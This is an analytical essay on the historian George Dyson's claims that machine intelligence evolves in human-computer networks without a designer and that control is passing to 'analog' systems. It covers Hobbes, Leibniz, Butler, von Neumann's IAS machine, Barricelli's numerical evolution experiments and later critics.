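# George Dyson on the evolution of machine intelligence beyond human control

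## George Dyson and the history he draws on

George Dyson (born 1953) is an American historian of technology who writes about computers, machine intelligence and boats. Since 1997 he has argued that machine intelligence evolves in networks of computers and people, and that nobody designs or controls the outcome. Since about 2015 he has also argued that the systems now taking control are "analog" in a special sense, even though they run on digital computers.

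Dyson argues mostly by telling history. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, a talk at Wake Forest University, Dyson (2000) called himself a historian, not a futurist, and explained that he looks for people who predicted the present because they may have seen a little further as well. The method is weak because a historian who looks for such people will find some, and has no reason to count those who were just as confident but wrong.

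Dyson grew up around one of the computers he writes about. His father, the physicist Freeman Dyson, became a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study, a private research institute in Princeton, New Jersey, in the year George was born. His mother, Verena Huber-Dyson, was a mathematical logician. He told Arntzenius (2010), in *Oral History Project Interview Transcript*, that when he was about eight he used to sneak into a barn full of parts left over from the Institute's computer, and that the computer's engineer, Julian Bigelow, was his hero. At twelve he started building a canoe in his bedroom. He left high school without a diploma. According to EG's conference profile, *George Dyson*, he spent three winters, starting at age 19, in a tree house 95 feet up a Douglas fir in British Columbia. He built kayaks, and his first book, *Baidarka* (1986), is about the Aleut kayak.

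He has no scientific training and says so. Dyson (1997), in *Darwin Among the Machines; or, the Origins of [Artificial] Life*, introducing an excerpt from his second book, warned readers to expect the "misconceptions of an amateur such as myself". He told Arntzenius that history is one of the few fields where lone amateurs can still contribute something serious.

Dyson's *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997) follows the idea of living and thinking machines from the seventeenth century to the internet, and treats evolution as a kind of intelligence. The publisher wanted "future" in the subtitle, but Dyson refused because it was a history book. *Turing's Cathedral* (2012) is about the computer that the mathematician John von Neumann built at the Institute after the Second World War, and draws on records that Dyson read there as a visitor in 2002 and 2003. *Analogia* (2020) presents his second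 claim at book length, beginning with the nineteenth-century campaign against the Chiricahua Apache and ending with the digital revolution giving way to something else.

### Hobbes, Leibniz and Butler

Dyson (2019), in *The Third Law*, divides the history of computing into an Old Testament, whose prophets supplied the logic, and a New Testament, whose prophets built the machines. Thomas Hobbes and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz are among the Old Testament prophets. For his ideas about evolution, Dyson draws on Samuel Butler, from whom he also took the title of his 1997 book.

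Hobbes opens *Leviathan* (1651) by asking why automata, engines that move by springs and wheels as a watch does, should not count as having "an artificial life". He calls the state "an artificial man", larger and stronger than a natural one, with the sovereign for its soul and the magistrates for its joints. In the fifth chapter he defines reason as "nothing but reckoning", the adding and subtracting of the consequences of names. *Leviathan* therefore contains both ideas Dyson draws on: that a being composed of many people can have a sort of life, and that thinking can be calculation. In notes on one of Dyson's talks, *George Dyson on Turing's Cathederal (ETech 2005)*, a blogger also credits Hobbes with inventing recursive functions (functions defined in terms of themselves), but the text does not support that claim.

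*Leviathan* fits Dyson's purpose less well in another respect. Hobbes's artificial man exists because people agree to make it, and a sovereign rules it. Hobbes likens their covenant to God's "let us make man". Dyson keeps the idea of a composite being, but his has no ruler and nobody intended to make it.

The claim about Leibniz is more technical. In March 1679 he wrote three pages of Latin on binary arithmetic, which the engineer Yves Serra (2010) translated into French and worked through in *Le manuscrit « De Progressione Dyadica » de Leibniz*. Leibniz's example is 93 times 14, or 1011101 times 1110 in binary. You can do this without a multiplication table. For each 1 in the multiplier, you write 1011101 shifted left to match that 1's position, and then you add up the columns.

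The machine does the same with marbles. A box has a row of holes, open where the number has a 1 and shut where it has a 0. Marbles drop through the open holes into channels underneath, then the box slides along one column and marbles drop again. A single marble stays in its channel, but when a channel holds two, one rolls into the next channel as the carry and the other falls into a tray. The marbles left in the channels at the end give the binary number 10100010110, which is 1302.

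In *An Artificially Created Universe*, a set of excerpts from *Turing's Cathedral*, Dyson quotes the passage on the holes and marbles and concludes that Leibniz had invented the shift register, a circuit that moves a row of bits sideways, 270 years early. He is right about the shifting, but calling the device a digital computer is generous, because it only multiplies and follows no program. Serra points out that Leibniz also never made clear how a gate would pass a marble only when another marble was present. Engineers have since filled in the gaps and built working models. Leibniz did have his decimal calculator built, but it probably never ran reliably, according to Strickland and Lewis (2022) in *Leibniz on Binary*.

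There is also no line of influence from Leibniz's marble machine to von Neumann's work at Princeton. Leibniz left the machine out of the paper on binary that he published in his lifetime, and the manuscript describing it was first printed in 1966, nine years after von Neumann died. According to the notes on the 2005 talk, von Neumann drew on Leibniz for his shift registers. If Dyson did say that, von Neumann cannot have got the idea from this manuscript.

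Butler was a young Englishman raising sheep in New Zealand when he sent his letter "Darwin Among the Machines" to a Christchurch newspaper in 1863. The letter treats machines as a new kingdom of life that is evolving much faster than animals did, and describes the pocket watch as a descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. Butler argues that people are breeding their own successors and will become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He calls for "war to the death" against machines, with every one destroyed. He adds that if this is already impossible, people's servitude to machines has begun.

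Dyson accepts the lineage and the loss of control but does not want a war against machines. In his 2000 talk he quoted John Wilkins, a seventeenth-century bishop, who argued against suppressing useful inventions merely because someone might abuse them, and he worried more about people growing stupid than about machines growing clever. He told Ash, in *The best books on The Origins of Computing*, that he does not believe machines will wake up and enslave mankind, since human beings are part of the system and it will not extinguish them. When Arntzenius suggested that people and computers are developing a symbiosis like that of man and dog, he agreed completely. The comparison is awkward for him because Butler used the dog to illustrate subjection, and a dog can live very well while deciding nothing.

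### Digital, analog and stored-program

In the ordinary sense, digital computing works with discrete symbols, such as bits, in separate steps that follow coded instructions. Analog computing works with continuous quantities, such as voltage or length. Dyson illustrates the difference with the problem of finding the middle of a road. You can measure the width, say to the nearest inch, and halve the number, but the answer is only as precise as the unit you chose. Or you can stretch a string across the road and fold it in half, which gives you the middle without using numbers. This method isn't limited by a unit, though a real string stretches and sags. Dyson grants that no precise line separates the two kinds of computing, since a tree responds continuously to its surroundings but records the years in discrete rings.

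A stored-program computer is a digital computer that keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data. Earlier machines received their instructions in other ways. Technicians spent days moving cables and resetting switches by hand to give a new problem to ENIAC, which the University of Pennsylvania built to calculate artillery tables for the US Army, according to The New York Review of Books' review of *Turing's Cathedral*. Other machines read their instructions one at a time from paper tape. In *Actually, Turing Did Not Invent the Computer*, the historian Thomas Haigh (2014) traces the first wave of stored-program machines to a single unfinished report from 1945, the "First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC", which carries only von Neumann's name although it came out of discussions among ENIAC's designers.

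### The IAS machine and the hydrogen bomb

Von Neumann assembled a small group of engineers at the Institute in late 1945 to build a computer. He had asked for about $100,000 a year for three years. A dozen engineers in their twenties and thirties finished the work in under five years for less than $1 million, most of it government money, using a good deal of war-surplus equipment. Some of the Institute's scholars were appalled. Elias Lowe, who studied ancient handwriting, cabled, "Mathematicians in our wing? Over my dead body!" The computer, which historians usually call the IAS machine, first ran late in 1950 and went into regular use in 1951.

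Its memory held 40,960 bits, about five kilobytes, as spots of charge on the faces of forty cathode-ray tubes. Each of its 1,024 numbered locations held a string of 40 bits, one in each tube. Dyson compares this to a desk clerk giving forty guests the same room number on forty floors. An instruction took 20 bits, ten for the operation and ten for an address, so a 40-bit string could be one number or two instructions. Nothing in the bits themselves showed which it was.

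Dyson writes that computers of this kind, which store their instructions as numbers in memory, erased the line between "numbers that mean things" and "numbers that do things". Suppose a program has to add up a hundred numbers in locations 200 to 299. It contains an order to add whatever is in location 200. After obeying that order, the machine treats it as a number and adds 1 to it, so that on the next round the order fetches the number in location 201. Von Neumann told his navy sponsors in 1946 that this ability was one of the things that made coding non-trivial. Dyson gives it more importance, because code stored this way can also copy and alter other code, as it did in the evolution experiments that Nils Barricelli ran on the machine from 1953.

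Dyson compares the arrangement to nuclear fission, because each 20-bit order called up 40 bits, two for one, and so set off a chain reaction. The comparison is only figurative, since the machine still carried out its orders one after another, but Dyson chose it with the machine's weapons work in mind. In the summer of 1951 a team from Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, brought a thermonuclear calculation to Princeton. It ran 24 hours a day for about 60 days, with duplicate runs to check many of the intermediate results. Dyson quotes Bigelow's recollection that only about half a dozen errors came to light, remarkably few for a machine whose memory tubes were so sensitive that someone walking into the room could upset them. "So it had come alive," Bigelow said. On 1 November 1952 the Ivy Mike test confirmed the calculation and destroyed the Pacific island of Elugelab.

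In Dyson's account, the bomb and the computer sped up each other's development. The weapon gave von Neumann a reason to build a computer and a sponsor to pay for it, and scientists could use the computer to find out whether a hydrogen bomb would work. Dyson describes a bargain in which scientists would get computers and the military would get bombs, and remarks that "it was the computers that exploded", contrary to von Neumann's expectations.

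The claim is well supported for the IAS machine but too narrow as an account of how computing began. ENIAC's first purpose was artillery, and Dyson himself told Ash that the British side of the story was code-breaking. The IAS machine was also used later for work beyond weapons, including weather prediction and the evolution of stars. The Institute lost interest in it once von Neumann was gone and shut it down at midnight on 15 July 1958.

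### How historians received *Turing's Cathedral*

Most reviewers liked *Turing's Cathedral*, some with reservations. Sullivan (2012), in *Physics Today*, found it "engaging and authoritative" on bombs and computers. Thimbleby (2012), in *Times Higher Education*, enjoyed reading about the people, though the magazine's standfirst calls the account "fascinating but rambling". The disputes are over how much credit Dyson gives to the IAS machine and to Alan Turing.

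The reviewer in Physics World (*Von Neumann's computer*, 2012) thought the book's most glaring flaw was that Dyson makes the IAS machine the first practical computer. EDSAC, at Cambridge in England, was running some 18 months earlier, in May 1949. Dyson has a good reply to the charge as worded, because he writes of the IAS machine that "It was not the first computer" and not even the second or third. But he had called it "the very first machine" in his 2000 talk, and in the book he traces the "entire digital universe" to its memory. An admiring reviewer in The New York Review of Books also described it as "the first genuine computer". Dyson probably contributed to the mistake, since a hostile reviewer and a friendly one both made it.

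It is easier to argue that the machine was influential than that it was first. By March 1953, the original and its eight completed copies held 37 of the 53 kilobytes of fast random-access memory on Earth. Physics World agrees that it was probably the most influential design of its era, but adds that computing would have ended up in much the same place without it because so many people were inventing the same thing at once.

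Haigh's objection about Turing is more fundamental. In 1936 Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, and showed that one universal version could imitate any other if given a coded description of it. Dyson presents von Neumann's computer as the physical realization of that idea. Haigh thinks the engineers of the late 1940s did not set out to build Turing's machine, and he names Dyson as an example of a recent habit of writing as if they had. Turing's paper was a thought experiment in logic. It contains no numbered memory locations and no instruction codes followed by addresses, and it never describes a machine that alters its own instructions. Haigh thinks the 1945 report would have been the same if Turing had never written the paper, except possibly for the report's notation for logic gates.

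The philosopher Jack Copeland gives Turing more credit. In *What Apple and Microsoft Owe to Turing* (HuffPost, 2013), he grants that von Neumann wrote the first paper on how to build the machine electronically, but holds that the fundamental conception was Turing's. There is reliable evidence that von Neumann knew Turing's 1936 paper, and Haigh accepts this. But knowing a proof that one machine can imitate all others is not the same as having a design for a computer, and Haigh has the stronger case on the engineering. Copeland can fairly credit Turing with the general idea of universality. Dyson stressed the same idea to Ash, that you build one machine in hardware and do everything else in software. Dyson called Turing's paper "more of a conception than a birth". Before his book came out, he told Arntzenius that its title was meant to forestall critics who would say that von Neumann took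 his ideas from Turing.

This criticism doesn't undermine Dyson's evolutionary argument, which requires only that machines whose code can rewrite code came into being and multiplied, as they did. But Haigh's complaint applies to more than Turing. A real machine can resemble an earlier abstraction without descending from it, and Dyson tends to treat resemblance as descent, with Leibniz's marbles as much as with Turing's tape. HeVtold Ash that a rival history by the logician Martin Davis, which he recommended, is exactly correct, whereas many other books, including his own, give up some technical accuracy "for the sake of a story".

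## The case that intelligence evolves in networks without a designer

*Darwin Among the Machines* is mostly history, and readers have to piece together its argument from scattered remarks. Dyson argues, roughly, that intelligence always comes from many parts that are not intelligent on their own, and that complex things arise when simpler things join together and stay joined. Computer code now copies and combines across networks, much as genes do in living populations. He therefore suggests that a new intelligence may be arising in those networks, with people among its parts and nobody designing the whole.

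"All intelligence is collective," Dyson writes in a passage that Salon's *Will the Net spawn intelligent life?* (1997) quotes. His examples are neurons, microprocessors and the molecules of a cell, and he thinks their intelligence accumulates "through the power of small mistakes" without a master plan. He extends the idea from brains to populations using the work of Nils Barricelli, who thought that a whole species could be intelligent because it solves problems. An unfit animal needs no intelligence to die, but a single neuron needs none to fire either, and brains are still intelligent. Dyson applies the same point to machines, so you can infer little about a network from the dullness of each computer in it. He is right that simple parts don't rule out an intelligent whole, but this doesn't show that a network will become intelligent, since a liver is also a huge collection of cooperating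 cells and doesn't think.

Symbiogenesis is the origin of complex organisms through the lasting union of simpler ones. The Russian botanist Konstantin Merezhkovsky introduced the theory in 1909. Lichens, in which an alga and a fungus live as one, are the familiar example. Scientists outside Russia mostly ignored or rejected the theory until the biologist Lynn Margulis argued, around 1970, that the mitochondria in our cells descend from free-living bacteria. Biologists now accept her claim about mitochondria, but they do not generally accept that most complexity arose by such unions, which is closer to what Dyson's argument requires. Dyson compares the process to writing a book, which would take much less time by combining words into sentences and sentences into chapters than by shuffling letters.

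In Dyson's account, software grew in the same way, from single instructions to subroutines, then to languages and operating systems. IBM's 650 computer came with 6,000 lines of code in 1954, and the first release of the company's OS/360 operating system in 1966 had nearly 400,000 instructions. Floppy disks later carried code from machine to machine, and then networks made copying almost instant.

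People belong to this system too. Dyson told Salon that the Net wouldn't work for a minute without the people at their desks, and he wrote that "we are forming a complex collective organism composed of individual intelligences". He also told Salon that the arrival of multicellular life was "the end of freedom" for single cells, and that people had now reached that stage. In *Darwin among the Machines*, a review for the engineering magazine IEEE Micro, Mateosian (1997) could not say whether the book had a thesis, but identified Dyson's remark that "nature, I suspect, is on the side of the machines" as central.

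### Von Neumann's automata and Baran's network

In the late 1940s von Neumann asked what a machine would need to build a copy of itself. He first imagined a machine moving among loose parts. According to *Digital Genesis* (Taylor, Dorin and Korb, 2015), the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested a simpler setting called a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state by a fixed rule based on the states of their neighbours. Von Neumann designed a pattern on the grid that could build any other pattern from a coded description. To reproduce, the pattern uses its own description twice. It follows the description as instructions for building the offspring, then copies the description into the offspring without interpreting it. Living cells use DNA in both these ways, and von Neumann devised the scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

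Von Neumann's design shows that self-reproduction depends on organization, not special chemistry, so code can reproduce itself. But he worked out the whole pattern in advance, so the design doesn't show that self-reproduction can start by itself. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with Barricelli's work, in which self-reproducing patterns formed out of scattered numbers.

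Dyson takes his network from the work of Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. In the early 1960s Baran wanted communications that would survive a nuclear attack. Telephone calls went through central exchanges, which a few missiles could destroy, so he proposed a mesh in which each station had links to several others. The sender's equipment would cut a message into small blocks, each station would pass a block along the best line still open, and equipment at the destination would put the blocks back in order. No station was in charge. Dyson needs something like this because the parts of a collective mind without a ruler must be able to communicate without one. But Dyson tends to treat a system without a central controller as if it also had no designer, and Baran designed his network carefully.

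### Barricelli's experiments

Barricelli, a Norwegian-Italian mathematician and viral geneticist, tried to come to Princeton in 1951 but had trouble getting a visa. Dyson (2012), in *A Universe of Self-Replicating Code*, recounts that Barricelli arrived early in 1953 and ran experiments on the IAS machine in 1953, 1954 and 1956. Taylor and Bianchi (2026), in *A Commentary on Nils Aall Barricelli's "Esempi Numerici di Processi di Evoluzione"*, believe that his 1954 paper was the first publication on experiments in computational evolution and artificial life. Few people noticed it. Von Neumann's papers on automata, published after his death, do not mention Barricelli, and Dyson suspects this was partly for fear of alarming the public.

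In that paper, now available in English as Barricelli (2026), *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes*, he argued that mutation and selection alone cannot start an evolution like that of living things, since a number that copies itself and sometimes changes is still only a number. He thought symbiosis between genes was also needed. If each gene has two forms, a union of *n* genes has 2ⁿ possible varieties, so ten genes give selection 1,024 varieties to act on.

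Barricelli's universe was a ring of 512 squares, each empty or holding an 8-bit number. He drew the starting numbers from a shuffled pack of cards. Under the reproduction rule he states in *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* (1962), a number *n* moves *n* squares to the right, or to the left if it is negative. If the square it reaches held a different number *m* before the move, a second copy of *n* goes *m* squares from where *n* started. If that copy also lands where a different number stood, *n* may gain a further copy in the same way. A number on its own therefore moves without multiplying.

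Take a row with 1 in square C and −1 in square D.

| Generation | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 1 | −1 | | |
| 1 | | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The 1 moves one square right, to D. Since D held −1, a second 1 goes one square left of C, into B. The −1 moves one square left, to C. Since C held 1, a second −1 goes one square right of D, into E. There are now four numbers instead of two, and in the next generation some identical copies land on the same square and merge, which leaves six.

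Another rule applies when different numbers collide. Suppose 1 and −1 had started with an empty square between them. Both would land on it, and under the simplest rule both would vanish. Under one of the mutation rules, the collision produces a new number. Its size is the distance between the nearest numbers on either side of that square in the old row, with a minus sign if their signs differ. Here the new number is −2.

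Groups of numbers soon formed that reproduced as units, which Barricelli called numerical symbioorganisms. For instance, the numbers 5, 1 and −3 formed the repeating sequence 5, −3, 1, −3, empty, −3, 1, empty. Two symbioorganisms could cross to produce offspring with some numbers from each, and he found that most successful new varieties came from crossing rather than mutation. Several damaged organisms side by side could restore the original pattern in a few generations, which none could have done alone.

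Parasites and stagnation kept disrupting Barricelli's runs. Some patterns died out when alone but reproduced beside a host, such as the pair 1, −1. They gradually destroyed the host and then died too. In the 1953 runs, single-number parasites multiplied so fast that they swamped everything else, until Barricelli changed the rule to let them reproduce only once per generation. Runs stagnated when one simple organism filled the universe, which happened within a few hundred generations. After that, no collisions produced mutations and nothing changed.

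Barricelli avoided this by using different mutation rules in different stretches of the ring. He also ran several universes in parallel, with slightly different reproduction rules, and swapped 50 to 100 consecutive numbers between them every 200 or 500 generations. With these changes, the experiments ran for more than 5,000 generations. In a 1956 run of three linked universes, one family of organisms eventually took over all three. Barricelli then put the family's form from generation 5,000 into a universe with its form from generation 1,800, and the earlier form disappeared within 27 generations.

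That is good evidence of selection, at least for survival under one set of rules. But Barricelli chose those rules and changed them whenever evolution stopped. He also admitted that later attempts would probably fail unless he reused the same combination. Dyson jokes that Barricelli "played God, on a very small scale", but that role fits poorly with the argument that intelligence evolves without a designer.

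Ashford and colleagues rebuilt the system in 2026 and again saw scattered numbers settle into repeating patterns that spread, in two dimensions as well as one. *Symbiogenesis*, a summary of the group's work, concludes that symbiotic interaction starts self-replicating structures and sustains open-ended evolution. The evidence for the first claim is stronger. At their workshop the researchers counted numbers and collisions and measured entropy, but they did not track stable sequences, as they would need to do to follow an evolving organism.

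Barricelli next had his organisms play Tac-Tix, a game on a six-by-six board. In 1959 and 1960, on an IBM 704 in New York and then at Brookhaven National Laboratory, he used their numbers as coded instructions for playing it. When two organisms competed for the same place, they played a game and the winner reproduced. Their play improved slightly over 2,300 generations. Barricelli estimated that they might need 10,000 generations, or about 80 hours of machine time, to get past the level of a human beginner in the first few games. In 1963, on the much larger Atlas computer at Manchester, they reached that level for a short time and got no better. He blamed limits on machine time and the number of instructions. He may have been right, but these experiments produced very little intelligence, even though they bear on it more directly than any of his others.

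Barricelli was careful about what he claimed. His 1962 paper opens by noting that the organisms "are not living, not in the sense commonly attributed to this term", and he asks readers not to confuse his mathematical terms with the biological ones. Cabinet's *Creative Evolution* nevertheless says he believed they were true organisms. The 1962 paper gives this some support, because it denies that they are only models and calls them a class of self-reproducing structures in their own right. Dyson reports the warning fairly, then writes that numerical symbioorganisms have since "proliferated explosively", by which he means ordinary software.

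### Software and the people who write it

Dyson considers the objection that people design and copy software, whereas living things reproduce themselves and an impartial environment selects among their random variations. He replies with a distinction from his father Freeman Dyson's book *Origins of Life* between replication, which makes an exact copy, as with genes, and reproduction, which makes a similar one, as with organisms. Freeman Dyson suggested that life began twice, once with creatures that had a metabolism but could not replicate exactly, and once with replicators that had no metabolism and lived off those creatures. George Dyson sees computers and their power supply as the metabolism and code as the replicator. He therefore compares a program to a strand of DNA, which also can't copy itself and needs a cell to do it. He concludes that software's dependence on a host makes the analogy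 with life stronger.

This answers half of the objection, since viruses evolve even though they cannot reproduce without a host. The other half concerns where the variations come from and who selects them. Genes mutate without regard to what the organism needs, but a programmer changes code to fix a fault or add a feature, and then somebody decides whether to keep the change. Dyson partly answers this too, because he expects "Lamarckian tendencies among machines", meaning that improvements acquired in use can pass straight to the next generation. Selection by people can also drive evolution, as it does in dog breeding.

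It is fair to say that software evolves, but it lacks a designer only in a weak sense. Although every program has designers, nobody designs all the world's software together, just as nobody designs the English language. This matters for control because a company that stops using a piece of code will not get rid of it if everyone else keeps copying it. But English isn't intelligent even though it has no designer, so Dyson still has to show that the network is intelligent.

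The philosopher Peter Suber complained about this gap in *Review of George Dyson, Darwin Among The Machines* (2001), where he calls the book "an argument disguised as an intellectual history". He admired the history and took the thesis seriously, but found that Dyson had left it in an "impressionistic state", in short reflections at the ends of chapters that had little connection to the evidence in them. Suber allowed that it might be too early to argue the thesis in detail. That is generous, since Dyson could at least have described what an unintelligent global network would look like, so that readers could tell it from an intelligent one.

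### From Google to self-replicating code

In 2005 Dyson offered what he thought was a better example, the search engine. His essay "The Gödel-to-Google Net" replies to the playwright Richard Foreman, who feared that instant access to information was making people wide and thin. The two pieces appeared together on the website Edge as Foreman and Dyson (2005), *The Pancake People, or, "The Gods Are Pounding My Head"*. An ordinary computer instruction has to give the exact address of the data it needs, whereas the machinery in a cell acts on the next molecule of the right kind that comes along. A search engine also finds things by their content rather than their location, and Dyson wrote that its correspondence with biology "is not an analogy, it's a fact of life". In his account, people are "unpredictable but statistically critical synapses". The likeness is real but narrow, because Google's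 engineers built the index on purpose, on top of machines that still use exact addresses.

That October Dyson visited Google and wrote "Turing's Cathedral", an essay whose title he later reused for his book. When he asked about the company's project to scan the world's libraries, one of his hosts, whom he does not name, said the books were not for people: "We are scanning them to be read by an AI." The remark came from one employee, and nobody has corroborated it. When asked about it at a conference the next month, a Google director was non-committal, according to a news report that Boing Boing excerpted.

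Dyson was bolder in 2012 than in 1998, when he had called the comparison between software and organisms "highly tenuous". In *A Universe of Self-Replicating Code*, he said that the self-replicating creatures people once worried about "did get loose", and that the digital universe was not a metaphor. He described returning to the basement room where the IAS machine's engineers had started work and finding that it was now the Institute's main server room. One powerful server there was dedicated to inspecting incoming data to keep out self-replicating code, which led Dyson to conclude that "Barricelli's experiment was a tremendous success."

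The story is appealing, but it proves less than Dyson thinks. People write computer viruses, mostly for money or mischief, and a virus can spread by copying itself without evolving. In the same talk, Dyson said of digital organisms able to travel at the speed of light that "maybe they don't exist now". His example of the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading systems sent share prices down and up again faster than people could follow, is better evidence because no firm designed the crash, even though firms had designed each of the trading programs.

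### Kelly and Hillis

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, shares much of this outlook. In the 2005 discussion, he said that computers can't do everything the human mind can, "but the children of computers will." His book *What Technology Wants* (2010) treats all technology as one system that continues biological evolution. He argues this partly because different people keep inventing the same thing at about the same time, which suggests to him that inventions don't depend on particular inventors. Dyson agrees that computing would have arrived without Turing or von Neumann. But Kelly is more confident about where the system is heading. He thinks people can learn its tendencies and steer the details, while Dyson mostly asks people to watch.

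In *Emergences*, a talk at which Dyson was present, the computer scientist Danny Hillis (2019) makes the thesis more concrete by arguing that superhuman intelligences already exist as corporations and nation states. He describes them as hybrids of people and machines with goals of their own, which may differ from those of their owners, staff and customers. Employees used to be able to ignore a policy that made no sense, but now software enforces the policy, and they can't solve a customer's problem even if they want to. Hillis adds that no individual can control such an organization because of W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which holds that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it must counter.

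This is easier to test than Dyson's version, because you can compare what a company does with what its founders wanted. The psychologist Alison Gopnik immediately made a similar comparison. She said that as corporations and states grew powerful with industrialization, people on average became healthier and had fewer accidents, so nothing guarantees that the goals of such bodies will conflict with ours. Hillis replied that it depends on the balance of power, which he thought technology was shifting towards the corporations. Neither settled the matter, but Gopnik's point is a valid objection to any argument that something will harm us simply because nobody controls it.

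### How the leading AI models came about

Some recent work supports Dyson on the origin of replicators. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, and colleagues reported in 2024 that self-replicating programs can arise among random ones. They joined short random programs in pairs, ran each pair as a single program that could rewrite itself, and separated the halves again. After many rounds, programs that copied themselves often appeared and took over, although nobody had written one or rewarded copying. Ashford and colleagues see a close parallel with Barricelli's work, except that the 2024 experiment used one fixed interpreter while Barricelli varied the rules themselves. In his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), Agüera y Arcas makes symbiogenesis central to both life and intelligence, much as Dyson did in 1997. The experiment itself shows only copying, and it depends on letting programs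 overwrite each other freely, which ordinary computers are designed to prevent.

A few companies deliberately built the most capable AI models. They chose the network design, the data and the training target, and paid enormous computing bills. Dyson's argument fits the training data better than it fits this design work. The models learned largely from text that huge numbers of people had put on the internet for other reasons, and nobody planned that collection as a whole. Engineers also did not write the models' skills line by line.

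The scanned books show both sides of this. In June 2025 a federal judge in California, William Alsup, ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case authors had brought against a leading AI company. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and thrown the paper away. It had hired a former head of partnerships from Google's scanning project to get the books. Alsup held that both training on the books and scanning the purchased copies were fair use, which is copying that US law allows without permission. He did not excuse the library of pirated copies that Anthropic had also built, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle those claims.

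So a company did scan books to be read by an AI, some twenty years after Dyson heard the phrase at Google. The remark was an excellent forecast, but it is poor evidence for evolution without a designer, because executives decided to scan the books, staff carried out the work and a judge could rule on whether it was legal. Models whose weights anyone can download fit Dyson's picture better. Strangers copy, retrain and merge them, and the versions people find useful spread. But nearly all of them descend from a model that some company or laboratory set out to build.

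## The case that control is passing to analog systems

From 2015 on, Dyson worried less about code and more about what networks of machines running code do together. In *Analog...The Revolution That Dares Not Speak Its Name*, his answer to Edge's annual question that year, he wrote that people should fear digital computers less and be "more worried about being controlled by analog ones".

Dyson's argument starts from biology. Living things keep their heredity in digital code, the strings of nucleotides in DNA, but control their behaviour with nervous systems, which have no code. His explanation is that changing one symbol in a digital instruction can change the result completely. This sensitivity is useful in evolution, which selects among changes over generations, but it is "a crippling handicap" for an animal that has to keep its balance from one millisecond to the next. Analog processes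 cope better with small errors. This may well explain why brains evolved as they did, but digital control can work too. Digital computers have flown airliners since the 1980s, with several machines checking one another.

Dyson made the distinction more exact in *The Third Law*. Digital and analog computers both convert patterns in space into patterns in time. A digital computer turns stored bits into a sequence of operations under the direction of a program, so whoever writes the program has control. A nervous system turns its structure directly into behaviour, and it acquires much of that structure by learning from the world. Its complexity lies in how its parts connect and how often signals pass between them.

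Dyson then claims that large networks of digital machines now work in this second way. "Bits are the new electrons," he writes. A vacuum tube responds to the flow of current, and no single electron matters. Similarly, a system that ranks web pages by popularity responds to how many people click and how often, and one lost click makes no difference. Engineers build these systems out of digital machines, just as they once built digital computers out of analog tubes. Dyson concludes that programmers can write every line of the code and still not control the network that runs it. This is plausible, and the flash crash of 2010 is an example, but it is less clear that the network's behaviour should be called "analog".

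### The four epochs of *Analogia*

*Analogia* presents the argument as a history in four epochs, in a passage that The Marginalian's *Trees, Whales, and Our Digital Future* quotes at length. In the first, people made tools by hand and nature remained in control. In the second, machines could make other machines, and nature began to fall under mechanical control. In the third, digital codes started copying themselves, beginning with punched cards and paper tape. In the fourth, "machines began taking the side of nature", and people were "still in the loop but no longer in control". They blamed "the algorithm", or whoever owned it, although no identifiable algorithm was in charge any more.

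Publishers Weekly describes *Analogia* as predicting that AI and nature will ally against humans in this last epoch. Dyson's passage is milder. He compares the fourth epoch to the first, when people lived among forces they neither controlled nor fully understood, and he thinks it helps to look back to that time. But he says only that the fourth epoch came "so gradually that almost no one noticed" and gives no test for when it began, so a reader who sees no such change has no way to check the claim.

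The book also gives examples of minds that may work without symbols. Dyson speculates that human language uses discrete sounds because it had to be understood over a noisy channel. Sound behaves differently in water, and he suggests that whales may communicate without breaking their thoughts into symbols.

Dyson's colonial history is more solid but supports his argument less. In 1886 the US Army used sunlight to flash Morse code across 60,000 square miles as it hunted the last free Apaches, a group of nineteen men, thirteen women and six children. The Army was plainly running the network and used it to control other people. Shepherd Express called *Analogia* "a curious book" and found the link between its strands fragile. That link is a 1716 conversation in which Leibniz urged Peter the Great to explore north-western America and suggested a computer that used black and white marbles.

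### How a map comes to control what it maps

Dyson's best evidence comes from systems that began as records of something and ended up shaping it. The clearest case is the live traffic map. A company gives drivers the map, and in exchange their phones report their location and speed. Drivers use the map to choose their routes, so it changes the traffic it measures.

Suppose 1,000 cars have to choose between two roads. Road A takes 10 + x/100 minutes when x cars use it, and road B takes 15 + y/100 minutes when y cars use it. If 900 drivers choose A, their trip takes 19 minutes, while the other 100 need only 16. The map shows the difference, so some drivers switch to B, and they go on switching until the two times are equal:

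10 + x/100 = 15 + (1,000 − x)/100

This gives x = 750. With 750 cars on A and 250 on B, both roads take 17.5 minutes and nobody gains by switching. No one assigned a car to a road, and no computer had to solve the equation. Dyson (2019) writes in *Childhood's End* that traffic comes under control "with no central model except the traffic itself".

However, the map's owner can still control the traffic. If the owner hides road B and the drivers rely on the map, all 1,000 cars take A and need 20 minutes. A less obvious method is to show A as 2.5 minutes slower than it really is, which moves 125 drivers to B without programming any of them. The traffic then settles at 625 cars on A and 375 on B, where the displayed times are equal but the real ones are 16.25 and 18.75 minutes. The average trip falls from 17.5 minutes to about 17.2, the lowest average these two roads allow, although everyone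 on B is worse off than before.

Dyson traces these systems back to SAGE, the American air-defence network of the late 1950s, which tracked aircraft in real time, and to Sabre, the airline reservation system that grew out of it. In his account, Sabre began as a map of available seats and came to control where airliners flew, "with decentralized intelligence". But American Airlines owned Sabre and knowingly listed its own flights ahead of its rivals' until US regulators, who also understood the practice, banned it in 1984.

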